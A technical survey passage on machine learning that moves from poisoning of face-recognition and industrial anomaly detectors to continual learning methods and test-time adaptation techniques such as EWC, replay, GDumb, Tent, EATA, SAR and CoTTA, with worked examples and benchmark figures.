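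The passcode rule prevents a stranger from adding a face that the phone has just rejected. Someone who knows the passcode could already unlock the phone. The attack in *Biometric Backdoors* used images that the system accepted, and Face ID doesn't require a passcode for accepted images. Its protection against such an attack comes from the matching threshold, the expiry of added data, and a separate network trained to resist photographs and masks.

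In the moving-mean detector, new points displace the honest data that anchored the mean. Apple, by contrast, describes expiry only for the additions, which suggests that the original enrolment stays as a fixed reference. If so, an attacker would have to keep renewing the poisoned data to retain access. Apple does not say how many matches it takes for additions to expire, so outsiders can't calculate how long an attacker would have.

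### Detectors that were harder to poison

Some systems that retrained themselves were harder to attack. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) studied detectors that monitor industrial equipment. These use an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and then reconstruct normal sensor readings. A large reconstruction error raises an alarm. Because equipment wears and conditions change, operators retrain the autoencoder on recent readings that caused no alarm.

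The attacker in their study could falsify sensor readings, for example by reporting that a full water tank was nearly empty so that it would overflow. On data from SWaT, a small-scale water treatment plant built for research, the detector resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that detectors of this kind were more robust than image classifiers or malware detectors.

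*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) later tested seven attacks on the same plant's data, with less reassuring results. Its simpler method moved the false readings step by step from normal values towards the planned attack. This succeeded for at least six of the seven attacks, whatever length of sensor sequence the detector analysed.

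The two studies are hard to compare directly. In the second, the team did not have the true readings during the recorded attacks, so it imitated the attacks by altering normal recordings. Each detector also modelled only three or four signals. The attacker knew the detector completely and controlled one sensor.

Even so, Kravchik and colleagues found some inherent robustness to poisoning. Sensor readings depend on one another and on earlier readings, so a false value has to fit a wider pattern. In many tests the attacker needed more poisoned data than there was original training data, which would take time and give operators more chances to notice.

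The detector's settings greatly affected how hard it was to poison. Two of the attacks changed the water level gradually, and at the standard alarm threshold they needed only one or two poisoned samples. Halving the threshold made many attempts at these attacks fail. On this plant's data the threshold could go even lower without causing false alarms, although a plant with noisier sensors might not have that margin. Analysing longer sequences of readings also made poisoning harder, and reduced the detector's overall score by only 2–4%.

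The team also tried running two detectors side by side, one trained on short sequences and one on longer ones, and counted an alarm from either as a detection. On artificial signals, a large attack required eight poisoned samples against the short-sequence detector alone, five against the long-sequence detector alone, and 62 against both together.

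## 2016 to now: protecting old knowledge while learning from labelled data

By 2016 many new perception systems were deep networks, far larger than the spam filters and face templates in the early attacks. Engineers wanted to update them with new labelled images without retraining on all the old ones. Researchers tried penalising changes to the weights that old tasks depended on, mixing old examples into the new training data, and giving each new task its own weights. Since about 2022, many have instead started from a large pretrained network and changed very little of it.

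### Penalising changes to important weights

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC). Suppose a network has learned task A from data $D_A$, which is no longer available, and now has to learn task B from data $D_B$. If the two datasets are independent, Bayes' rule gives the probability of the weights $\theta$ in the light of both:

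$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B)$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary training error on B with its sign reversed, and the last term does not depend on the weights. All the information about A is therefore in the middle term, the probability of each setting of the weights after learning A. In a deep network this probability is too complicated to calculate, so EWC approximates it with a bell curve centred on $\theta_A^*$, the weights at the end of training on A.

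The curve is narrow in directions where a small change would badly damage A. Its shape comes from the Fisher information matrix $F$, which near a minimum equals the curvature of A's error but needs only first derivatives to calculate. Minimising B's error together with this approximation means minimising

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(\theta-\theta_A^*)^{\top} F\,(\theta-\theta_A^*)$$

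where $\lambda$ sets how much A counts relative to B. The matrix has a row and a column for every weight. For ResNet-50, with about 25 million weights, that makes more than 600 trillion entries. EWC therefore keeps only the diagonal, one importance value $F_i$ per weight:

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(F_1 d_1^2 + F_2 d_2^2 + \dots\right)$$

where $d_i$ is the distance that weight $i$ has moved since the end of training on A.

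The two-weight model used earlier to explain forgetting also shows the drawback of this shortcut. Task A has the input (1, 1) and the target 1, which the weights (0.5, 0.5) fit. Task B has the input (1, 0) and the target −0.5.

| Training on B | Final weights | Output on A (target 1) | Output on B (target −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0 | −0.5 |
| Diagonal EWC, λ = 1 | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
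| Diagonal EWC, λ = 9 | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| EWC with the full matrix | (−0.5, 1.5) | 1 | −0.5 |

All four entries of task A's importance matrix are 1. The two off-diagonal entries reflect that A depends only on the sum of the weights, so the full penalty is zero whenever a fall in one weight is matched by an equal rise in the other, and training can satisfy both tasks. The diagonal penalty penalises each weight's change separately, so the second weight stays where it is. With λ = 1 the trained model is half wrong on each task, and a larger λ only moves error from A to B.

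Kirkpatrick and colleagues expected that, because large networks have so many weights, a good solution for B would usually exist close to the one for A. They tested EWC on handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in a different order for each task. It learned many such tasks in sequence with only a modest rise in errors, which dropout, the best method in the 2013 retest, could not do. A penalty that treated all weights as equally important protected the first task but kept the weights from changing enough to learn the second. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication with the same title, also found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting and slightly slowed new learning.

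The other test was a sequence of ten Atari games, in which playing all ten at human level earned the maximum total score of 10. The score stayed below 1 without EWC, while the network learned to play several games with it. But the system also relied on a separate replay memory for each game, a module that recognised which game it was playing, and a few weights reserved for each game.

EWC calculates the importance values in a separate step after each task. Synaptic Intelligence, from Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, calculates them during training. Each small change in a weight lowers the error by roughly the change times the gradient, with the sign reversed. The method adds up these contributions over a whole task to get $\omega_k$ for weight $k$, then divides by the square of the distance $\Delta_k$ that the weight moved:

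$$\Omega_k = \sum_{\text{old tasks}} \frac{\omega_k}{\Delta_k^2 + \xi}$$

The small constant $\xi$ prevents division by zero. As in EWC, the penalty for moving a weight is the weight's importance times its squared distance from its old value. Zenke and colleagues prove that when the error is quadratic, this importance, averaged over random starting weights, is proportional to the curvature. Synaptic Intelligence also treats every weight separately. If both weights in the example had started at zero, they would have had equal importance after learning A, and the penalty would again have kept the model away from (−0.5, 1.5).

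*Learning without Forgetting* (2016) constrains the network's outputs instead of its weights:

1. Run each new image through the old network and record the probabilities it gives for the old classes.
2. Add output units for the new classes and train only those until they settle.
3. Train all the weights together, so that the new outputs match the new labels and the old outputs match the recorded probabilities.

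Distillation means training a model to reproduce another model's outputs. *Learning without Forgetting* does this using only new images, which may be a poor sample of the old task. The paper compares its results with those of A-LTM, an almost identical method whose developers concluded that old data were necessary. They had started with small datasets and added large ones, whereas *Learning without Forgetting* started with large datasets, such as ImageNet, and added small ones, which is closer to updating a finished product.

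The method also assumes that old and new tasks have separate outputs, but a driving camera has the same classes in fog as on clear days. If the old network misclassifies a pedestrian in fog as a pole, the recorded probabilities favour "pole" while the label is "pedestrian". The two-weight model has the same conflict, since the old output on B's input is 0.5 and the label is −0.5. Weighting the two targets equally gives (0, 0.5) again.

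### Replaying old examples

In the two-weight model, replaying one stored example of A during training on B is enough to reach (−0.5, 1.5).

With real data the memory is usually too small for every old example, so the system has to choose what to keep. Reservoir sampling makes a fair random choice even when nobody knows how long the stream will be or where one task ends. It stores the first $M$ examples. After that, the $n$-th example enters with probability $M/n$ and replaces a stored one at random. With a memory of 1,000, the 20,000th image has a 5% chance of entering. Any earlier example was in the memory with probability $M/(n-1)$ and survives this step with probability $1-1/n$, so its chance becomes

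$$\frac{M}{n-1}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \frac{M}{n}$$

which is the same as the newcomer's. The model trains on whatever is in the memory many times, including anything an attacker has planted there.

iCaRL, which Rebuffi and colleagues designed for class-incremental learning, chooses more carefully. It divides a fixed memory equally among the classes seen so far. For each class it picks images whose average description by the network is close to the average for the whole class. It trains on new and stored images together, using distillation to preserve the old outputs. To classify an image, it finds the class whose stored images have the nearest average description.

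Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, uses stored examples to check updates. Before each step it calculates the gradient $g$ on the new examples and the gradient $g_k$ on the stored examples of each old task $k$. To a first approximation, the step won't harm task $k$ if

$$g \cdot g_k \ge 0$$

If $g$ fails this test for any old task, GEM replaces it with the closest vector that passes for all of them. The test allows the error on old tasks to fall but not to rise, so learning a new task can still improve performance on old ones.

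In the two-weight model, this test does not detect the damage from the first step on B, which lowers the output on A to 0.9 with the same step size of 0.1 as before. From then on, GEM changes each step so that the second weight rises by as much as the first falls, which keeps the output on A at 0.9. Training ends at (−0.5, 1.4), with B correct and A off by 0.1.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato avoided training directly on the stored examples because they expected the network to overfit to them. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) does train on them, but also stores the network's outputs $z$ from the time each image entered the memory. These contain more information than a label, such as how much a truck looked like a bus. The training error becomes

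$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z - h_\theta(x)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(y, f_\theta(x)\big)$$

where the averages run over stored images $x$ with labels $y$, $h_\theta$ is the current output before conversion to probabilities $f_\theta$, and $\ell$ is the usual classification error. The basic version leaves out the last term, and the version called DER++ includes it. With reservoir sampling, neither needs to know when one task ends and another begins.

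Generative replay, which Shin and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses generated images in place of stored ones. A generator network learns to produce images resembling the old data, and the old classifier labels them. When new data arrives, both networks train on a mixture of new images and generated ones. The generator can forget too, so its errors can build up over successive tasks.

### Giving new tasks their own weights

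Freezing a network's weights prevents new training from overwriting them. Progressive networks, which Rusu and colleagues introduced in 2016, freeze the existing network when a new task arrives and add another one beside it. Connections from the old layers let the new network use features that the old one learned. Accuracy on old tasks stays exactly the same, but the system grows with every task. *Learning without Forgetting* notes that the extra weights have to be trained from scratch, so this approach can do worse than ordinary retraining when new data is scarce.

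Dynamically expandable networks limit network growth by adding units only when the existing ones can't learn the new task. PackNet keeps the network's size fixed. After each task, it removes the least useful weights, freezes the rest and uses the freed weights for the next task, so it eventually runs out of free weights.

Most of these methods assume task-incremental learning, so a camera using one would need some other way to recognise fog.

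| Approach | Old data needed during new training | Extra storage | Labels and task information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, Synaptic Intelligence | None | Old weights and an importance value for each | New labels; when each task ends |
| Learning without Forgetting | None | Old network's outputs on the new images | New labels; separate outputs for each task |
| Replay | Stored examples | The examples, and for Dark Experience Replay also their old outputs | Labels for new data and usually for stored data; GEM also needs task identity |
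| Generated replay | None | A generator | New labels; the old classifier labels generated images |
| Progressive networks | None | Another network for every task | New labels; task identity in training and use |
| Frozen pretrained backbone | Usually none | A large network and small additions | New labels; someone must have pretrained the network on a large dataset |

### GDumb

In *GDumb* (2020), Prabhu, Torr and Dokania asked how well a system could do using only its stored examples. GDumb fills a fixed-size memory from the stream while keeping the classes balanced. When the memory is full and an image of an under-represented class arrives, it replaces a random image from the largest class. Whenever someone needs predictions, GDumb trains a new network from scratch on the memory alone, without trying to preserve what an earlier network learned.

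They compared it with published results for many methods. This table gives final accuracy on handwritten digits that arrived in pairs, with and without a hint at test time about which pair an image came from.

| Method | With the hint | Without the hint |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 98.6% | 19.8% |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 99.1% | 19.7% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 99.6% | 24.2% |
| Generated replay | 99.5% | 91.2% |
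| GEM | 98.4% | 92.2% |
| GDumb | 99.8% | 97.8% |

A network that recognised only the last pair of digits would score about 20% without the hint, so EWC and Synaptic Intelligence had kept almost nothing useful. A penalty can only preserve distinctions the network has already learned, and these networks had never had to tell apart digits from different pairs. Replay puts digits from different pairs in the same batch. The shuffled-digit tests that had made EWC look strong didn't require networks to distinguish digits across tasks, because every task contained all ten digits.

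On CIFAR-10, with a single pass over the stream and 1,000 stored images, GDumb scored 61.3% by ordinary training on the stored images alone. The more complex methods learned from the whole stream but scored lower. The best competing replay method scored 49.3% and GEM 17.5%. Generated replay used about eleven times as much memory and scored 15.3%, almost the same as the 15.0% for a network with no protection against forgetting.

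A method's rank depended heavily on how researchers divided the same images. When the network learned CIFAR-100 in 20 groups of classes, with 2,000 stored images, GDumb's final accuracy was 24.1% and iCaRL's was 42.9%. When the network started with 50 classes and then learned the other 50 one at a time, GDumb averaged 58.4% and iCaRL 44.2%.

In another test on CIFAR-100, with hints and at most 1,105 stored images, TinyER, a simple method that mixes stored images into each batch, did best with 68.5%. GEM scored 61.2%, GDumb 60.3% and progressive networks 59.2%. EWC scored 42.4%, slightly below the network with no protection. Overfitting to a small memory was evidently less of a problem than Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had feared.

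GDumb took 60 seconds to train in a comparison where EWC took 250 and GEM 5,238, even though it ran on a slower processor. But it has to retrain whenever someone needs predictions from an updated memory, and both the memory and the images in these tests were small. It also needs to store raw images, which *FETCH* (2024) points out may be impossible for licensing or privacy reasons.

Preventing forgetting is of limited use if a network hasn't learned good features. In *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024), Prabhu, Sinha, Dokania and colleagues tested what networks gain from learning features on such a stream. They passed raw pixels through a random transformation fixed before any data arrived, and trained only a linear classifier on the result. The method stored no images, yet its random features were better than those that deep networks had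 learned in a single pass.

### Comparisons with equal computing budgets

Most continual learning research limits how many old images a system may store but not how long it may train. In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) argued that many companies face the opposite limits. They estimated that storing one large benchmark in the cloud cost no more than 6 cents a month, while training one method on it cost about $100.

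They therefore let every method keep all past data but gave each the same amount of computation per update. The main test began with the 1.2 million images of ImageNet and added another 1.2 million, from 1,000 new classes, over 20 updates. The baseline used all its computation to train on randomly chosen stored images, balanced by class, and could process 600,000 images per update. Distillation methods also run the old network on each image, so they got two thirds as many training steps as the baseline. Methods that search for the most informative images to replay got half as many as the baseline.

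No method consistently beat the baseline. When new ImageNet classes arrived in groups, the best distillation method came close, with an average accuracy of 64% against the baseline's 64.9%. On photographs of landmarks, presented in the order people had uploaded them, it scored 26.4% against 35.7%. The final gap on the landmarks was 11.4 points with a small compute budget and 3.9 points with one ten times as large, which suggests that distillation did worse mainly because it needs extra computation. Methods that used more computation to choose images also did worse than random choice. Training only on the newest images made the network forget ImageNet completely, even with all the old images in storage.

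The same year, Ghunaim and colleagues also found that a simple replay method beat more elaborate ones, this time on a data stream that kept moving while slower methods trained. These results apply to manufacturers that can keep their data and retrain in a data centre. They are less relevant to a hospital that must delete its images, where a penalty or distillation might be the only option.

### Frozen backbones and learned prompts

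Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues also tried training only the last layer. On the landmarks, this ended 23.7 points behind training the whole network when the network was pretrained on ImageNet, and 9.5 points behind when it was also pretrained on a billion Instagram images. Training only the last layer of the network with the extra pretraining beat training all of the ImageNet-only network by 8.1 points on average.

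Researchers call the pretrained part the backbone. If it stays frozen, the system only has to add new classes on top of it. Janson and colleagues (2022) averaged a frozen backbone's descriptions of each class's training images and assigned every test image to the class with the nearest average. This simple method scored 88.5% on CIFAR-100, with its classes learned in ten groups, without storing images or using hints. It beat most of the specialised methods that started from the same backbone.

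A linear classifier on a frozen backbone can also avoid the problem with diagonal EWC. If it trains with squared error, the full importance matrix summarises the old data exactly, and learning in sequence gives the same result as training on everything at once. If the backbone represents each image as 768 numbers, the matrix has about 590,000 entries, which is easy to store. *Online Analytic Exemplar-Free Continual Learning with Large Models for Imbalanced Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses this approach for driving images.

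Other methods adjust what the backbone does without overwriting its weights. A vision transformer, now the usual backbone, cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. A prompt is a few extra learned lists that the system feeds in alongside the patches. L2P, an early method of this kind, uses the frozen backbone to compute a description of the image, selects the prompts that best match it, and runs the backbone again with those prompts. Training changes only the prompts and the classifier. CODA-Prompt blends many prompts in proportions that depend on the image, rather than selecting some of them.

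Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds a small correction to the backbone's large weight matrices. A matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A are thin matrices. At the size used in *LCA* (2026), correcting a 768 × 768 matrix takes about 98,000 trainable numbers instead of the 590,000 in the full matrix. Corrections learned for different tasks can interfere with one another, and many recent papers propose ways to keep them apart or penalise changes to them.

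*MLoRA* (2026) compares several such methods on class-incremental learning in ten steps. ImageNet-R contains sketches, cartoons and other renderings of 200 ImageNet classes, ImageNet-A contains photographs that are unusually hard to classify, and CUB contains 200 species of birds. The figures are accuracy over all classes after the tenth step.

| Method | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | CIFAR-100 | CUB |
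|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-LoRA (2025) | 77.3% | 56.0% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| LoRA-P&M (2025) | 80.0% | 56.6% | 88.5% | 78.3% |
| EWC-LoRA (2026) | 72.9% | 59.9% | 87.9% | 72.6% |

EWC-LoRA, which applies EWC's penalty to low-rank corrections, did best of the three on ImageNet-A but worst on ImageNet-R and CUB. On CIFAR-100, all three scored about the same as Janson and colleagues' class-average method from 2022. The comparison is inexact because pretraining differed, but the similar scores suggest that most of the accuracy on this benchmark comes from the backbone.

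Prompt methods can still compete on ImageNet-R. *Learning Probabilistic Prompt for Continual Learning* (2026) reports about 78–79% accuracy for VQ-Prompt, a recent prompt method. The methods differ more when the classes arrive in more steps. In *SR²-LoRA* (2026), CODA-Prompt's final accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 70.0% with 20 steps to 48.9% with more, while the paper's own low-rank method fell only from 79.5% to 74.9%.

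In some of these tests, the "new" classes were also in the pretraining data. The usual backbone for ImageNet-R was pretrained on ImageNet, which includes all the same classes, so a network that has already learned to recognise goldfish has to recognise a drawing of one. *Janus-LoRA* (2026) also tests backbones pretrained in other ways, including DINO, which learned from images without labels. A class or sensor unlike anything in the pretraining data would be a harder test.

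### CLAD and natural change on the road

*CLAD* (Verwimp, Yang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed continual learning papers from three large conferences in 2021. Of 188 classification experiments, 90% divided an ordinary dataset into groups of classes and presented each group only once. Only 1.5% included gradual change.

The CLAD benchmark uses dashboard-camera images from four Chinese cities. Its classification track, CLAD-C, presents 22,249 labelled objects in the order the cameras recorded them, over three days and three nights. The six classes include cars, pedestrians and tricycles. The scenes change quite suddenly from highways to city streets and more slowly from day to night, and the benchmark doesn't signal either change. Pedestrians become rare at night, and at times every class except cars disappears.

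This exposes a kind of forgetting that doesn't appear with equal-sized groups of classes. When a network trained only on the incoming images, its accuracy on each class rose and fell with how common that class had recently been. Overall accuracy would hide this, since a network can score well by recognising cars. CLAD-C therefore averages accuracy over the six classes, and tests the network at every switch between day and night instead of only at the end.

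The unprotected network scored 36.8% on this measure. Storing 1,000 objects and replaying the rare classes more often raised the score to 53.5%. In a 2021 competition, the top three teams reached 68.6%, 65.5% and 64.5%, all using replay. The winner kept a separate reservoir for each class, so cars could not fill the memory.

The winning team also enlarged the object images from 32 × 32 pixels to 224 × 224, the size used to train its backbone, and reported that this greatly affected the result. Enlarging an image lets the network use features it already has, although it adds no information. *Energy-Efficient Continual Learning for Autonomous Driving* later found that combining several methods on CLAD-C gave only slightly higher accuracy than simple replay, too little to justify the extra energy.

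The second track, CLAD-D, requires the network to find objects in whole images as well as classify them. Training moves from clear city streets to highways, then night, then rain. The score is mean average precision, which is higher when the network finds more objects with fewer false alarms. Training with no protection against forgetting scored 59.8, and the third-placed team, which used replay, scored 59.0. The winner scored 74.7 with replay and distillation, but gained more than 15 points by replacing its convolutional backbone with a transformer. That change also cut forgetting from 14.3 points to 1.7. The transformer had about four times as many parameters as a ResNet-50, so its size may explain part of the improvement.

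*ContinualDrive* (2026) goes beyond perception and tests updates to planners, which decide where the car should go. In both CLAD tracks, people had labelled every training object in advance, but a car that updates itself on the road has only unlabelled images.

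## From 2020: adapting to unlabelled data during use

A car has to act on each frame within a fraction of a second, so it can't wait for annotators to label the frame. Unlabelled frames still contain usable information. Signals inside the network change when fog lowers the contrast, the output shows how confident the network is, and predictions for altered copies of the same frame may agree or disagree.

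In 2020 Sun and colleagues proposed test-time training, in which the network also learns during ordinary training to tell which way up an image is. On the road, the computer can rotate a frame by a known amount, which gives the network a correct answer to train on. Engineers have to build in this rotation task before release. Most later methods instead start from any trained network and use only its own signals and predictions.

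### Batch normalisation

A vision network processes an image in layers. Each layer has many channels, and each channel records how strongly one learned pattern appears at every position. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a step that keeps these values in a steady range. For each channel it subtracts the mean $\mu$, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

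$$\hat{x}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad y=\gamma\hat{x}+\beta$$

During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch of images. After training, the network uses fixed values estimated from the training data, because Ioffe and Szegedy wanted the output for an image to depend only on that image.

The fixed values no longer match the data when the weather changes. In an invented example, a channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 on clear days. Fog halves every value and adds 8, so the mean becomes 13 and the standard deviation becomes 2.

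| | Weak response | Strong response |
|---|---|---|
| Value on a clear day | 6 | 14 |
| After clear-day normalisation | −1 | 1 |
| Value in fog | 11 | 15 |
| After clear-day normalisation | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| After normalisation with fog statistics | −1 | 1 |

With the clear-day statistics, later layers receive values that were rare in training. The fog statistics can be calculated without labels, and they restore the original values exactly because the fog in this example only shifted and rescaled the channel. They could not recover details hidden by fog, such as a pedestrian's legs.

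Schneider, Rusak and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-C, the collection of artificially corrupted photographs, in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020). Replacing the stored statistics with those of the corrupted images cut ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7% to 62.2%. Every network family they tried improved, typically by about 10 points.

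A few images give a poor estimate of the new statistics, so they also blended old and new:

$$\bar{\mu}=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{train}}+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{new}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of new images, and the training statistics are weighted as if they came from $N$ images. The variance follows the same rule. With $N=16$, a single new image has a weight of 1/17. Adapting to one image reduced the error to 71.4%, and adapting to eight reduced it to 65.0%. Without the training statistics, it took about eight images to do better than no adaptation.

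This method doesn't change the trained weights, so a car that keeps the old statistics can return to the source model at any time. Ioffe and Szegedy wanted a trained network's output to depend only on its input, but with this method an image's predicted label can also depend on the other images in the batch, including any that an attacker supplied.

### Tent: training for confidence

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, also changed some of the weights. Their method makes the network more confident, as measured by the entropy of its predictions:

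$$H=-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. On corrupted images, Wang and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy were more often right, and that stronger corruption raised the entropy.

For each batch, Tent works as follows:

1. Normalise every layer with the batch's own statistics and predict the labels.
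2. Calculate the average entropy of the predictions.
3. Change the scales and shifts in the normalisation layers by a small step of size $\eta$ to lower that entropy.

$$\gamma \leftarrow \gamma-\eta\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial\gamma},\qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta-\eta\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial\beta}$$

The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, and Tent leaves the rest fixed. The new values take effect from the next batch.

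A model with two classes, pedestrian and pole, shows what this does. It computes a score $z$ and gives "pedestrian" the probability $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The slope of the entropy is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z}=-z\,p(1-p)$$

so lowering the entropy pushes a positive score up and a negative one down. Suppose the model gives an image a 70% chance of being a pedestrian, and the update adjusts only a shift added to the score, with a step size of 1. The error in the table is the usual one for classifiers, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class.

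| | Probability of pedestrian | Error if it is a pedestrian | Error if it is a pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| After 1 update | 74% | 0.31 | 1.33 |
| After 10 updates | 94% | 0.06 | 2.89 |

Tent's update is the same whether a prediction is right or wrong, because the calculation doesn't use the true label. Tent helps when most of the predictions it strengthens are already right.

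A model can also minimise entropy by giving every image the same class with complete confidence. Wang and colleagues guard against this by calculating the update from a whole batch, whose images share the same scales and shifts, but that doesn't always work. If we add a second image to the example, with a 40% chance of being a pedestrian, its gradient pushes the shared shift down. The first image's gradient pushes the shift up by more, because the model is more confident about that image. The shift therefore rises, and by the seventh update the model classifies both images as pedestrians.

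Tent often worked well. Its error on ImageNet-C, averaged over all severities, was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for updating the normalisation statistics alone. It failed on a larger change, from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, where it raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. A method that trained on the labelled digits and the unlabelled house numbers together had an error of 38.7%.

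### EATA: choosing images and protecting the source model

Tent learns from every image, even when its prediction is little better than a guess. In *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that learning from the images with the highest-entropy predictions could make a network worse. Their method, EATA, skips any image whose prediction entropy exceeds 40% of the maximum and gives the most weight to the most confident of the rest. It also skips images whose predictions closely resemble the running average of predictions for images it has already used, since they would add little.

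On images with severe Gaussian noise, the two filters lowered the error from Tent's 71.6% to 65.0% and reduced the number of images that needed a training step from 50,000 to 19,121. But the entropy filter measures only confidence. With two classes, the 40% limit means a confidence of about 92%, so the filter would skip the 70% pedestrian in the example above but accept a pole that the model was 95% sure was a pedestrian.

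EATA's other fix addresses forgetting, which in test-time adaptation means losing abilities that the source model had when its makers tested it. The car has no labelled images to repeat those tests after an update. The updated model could lose accuracy on clear days, or on classes that haven't appeared since the fog began. Updating only 1% of the parameters doesn't prevent this, because the scales and shifts act on every layer's signals.

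Niu and colleagues confirmed the loss by testing networks on clean ImageNet photographs after adapting them to corrupted ones. Tent's accuracy on the clean photographs fell below the source model's even when they reset the network before each new corruption. Without resets, it dropped towards zero after three corruptions.

To prevent this, EATA adds the penalty from elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to parameters that mattered for the old task. The importance of each parameter is normally calculated from labelled training data, but EATA calculates it before adaptation begins from up to 2,000 unlabelled images of the kind the model was trained on, using the source model's own predictions as labels. About 300 images were enough. With the penalty, clean accuracy stayed close to the source model's throughout the 15 corruptions, and accuracy on the corrupted images barely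 fell.

These clean-accuracy figures come from networks that were allowed to adapt again to the clean images during the test, so the figures are less informative about accuracy in the first frames after a car leaves the fog.

### SAR: unstable gradients

Most of these experiments used shuffled images with one kind of corruption at a time, in batches of 64 or more. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried three harder kinds of stream. One mixed all 15 corruptions, one supplied a single image at a time, and one presented images class by class.

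Batch normalisation caused much of the problem. No single mean suits a batch that mixes foggy and noisy images, and a single image gives a poor estimate of any mean. Networks that use group or layer normalisation, which calculate statistics within each image rather than across the batch, were more stable, but Tent could still make them collapse and give every image the same label. The gradients suddenly became very large just before a collapse and fell almost to zero afterwards.

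Niu and colleagues could not simply discard images with large gradients, because what counts as large varies between networks and corruptions. Their method, SAR, uses EATA's entropy limit to remove some of them. For the rest, it looks for weights where a bad update would do little damage:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\;H(\theta+\epsilon)$$

At each step, SAR moves the adjustable weights a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises entropy fastest, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the weights as they were before the move. This favours flat regions, where entropy stays low even if the weights shift a little. If average entropy falls low enough to suggest collapse, SAR restores the weights from before adaptation began.

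The table gives average accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity.

| Network and stream | No adaptation | Tent | EATA | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation: mixed corruptions | 18.0% | 2.3% | 26.8% | – |
| One image at a time | 18.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | – |
| Class by class | 18.0% | 2.1% | 0.9% | – |
| Vision transformer, layer normalisation: mixed corruptions | 29.9% | 16.5% | 55.7% | 57.1% |
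| One image at a time | 29.9% | 47.7% | 46.6% | 56.3% |
| Class by class | 29.9% | 47.3% | 49.9% | 58.0% |

Random guessing among 1,000 classes would score 0.1%. The choice of network made more difference than the choice between EATA and SAR. SAR's averages also hide some failures. On a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, SAR cut accuracy on snow from 40.4% to 23.9% when images arrived class by class. On the transformer, most of SAR's success on snow and frost came from the restoring rule, so the search for flat regions had not prevented collapse there. A 2025 sequel, *Adapt in the Wild*, adds constraints on the network's internal features to make collapse less likely.

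MEMO, a method from 2021, makes many altered copies of each image, adapts the network until its predictions for them are confident and consistent, and then restores the source model. Restoring the model after every image rules out both collapse and forgetting, but it also prevents MEMO from building on what it learned from earlier images. MEMO scored 39.1% on the transformer in all three streams. It took about 1.1 seconds per image on a data-centre processor, compared with about 0.002 seconds for SAR.

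### CoTTA: an averaged teacher

Tent uses one network both to produce the predictions and to learn from them, so a mistake can reinforce itself. When conditions keep changing, these mistakes accumulate. Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, designed CoTTA for this situation. It keeps two copies of the network, a student that learns and a teacher that supplies its pseudo-labels. The teacher's weights $\theta'$ are a running average of the student's weights $\theta$:

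$$\theta'_{t+1}=\alpha\,\theta'_t+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{t+1}$$

The car acts on the teacher's predictions. With the common setting $\alpha=0.999$, a sudden change in the student's weights moves the teacher's weights only a thousandth as far at that step. After 1,000 updates, the source weights still make up 37% of the teacher's average.

A slowly updated teacher can still be wrong about an unfamiliar image. When the source model's confidence on an image is low, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over 32 copies altered with changes such as colour shifts, blur or noise. It skips this step when the source model's confidence is high, because the alterations sometimes made those predictions worse.

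CoTTA protects against forgetting by randomly restoring weights. After every update, each of the student's weights has a 1% chance of being reset to its source value. About 63% of the weights have been reset at least once after 100 updates, and more than 99% after 500. This lets the student train all its weights without drifting far from the source model. Unlike EATA's penalty, restoration treats important and unimportant weights alike.

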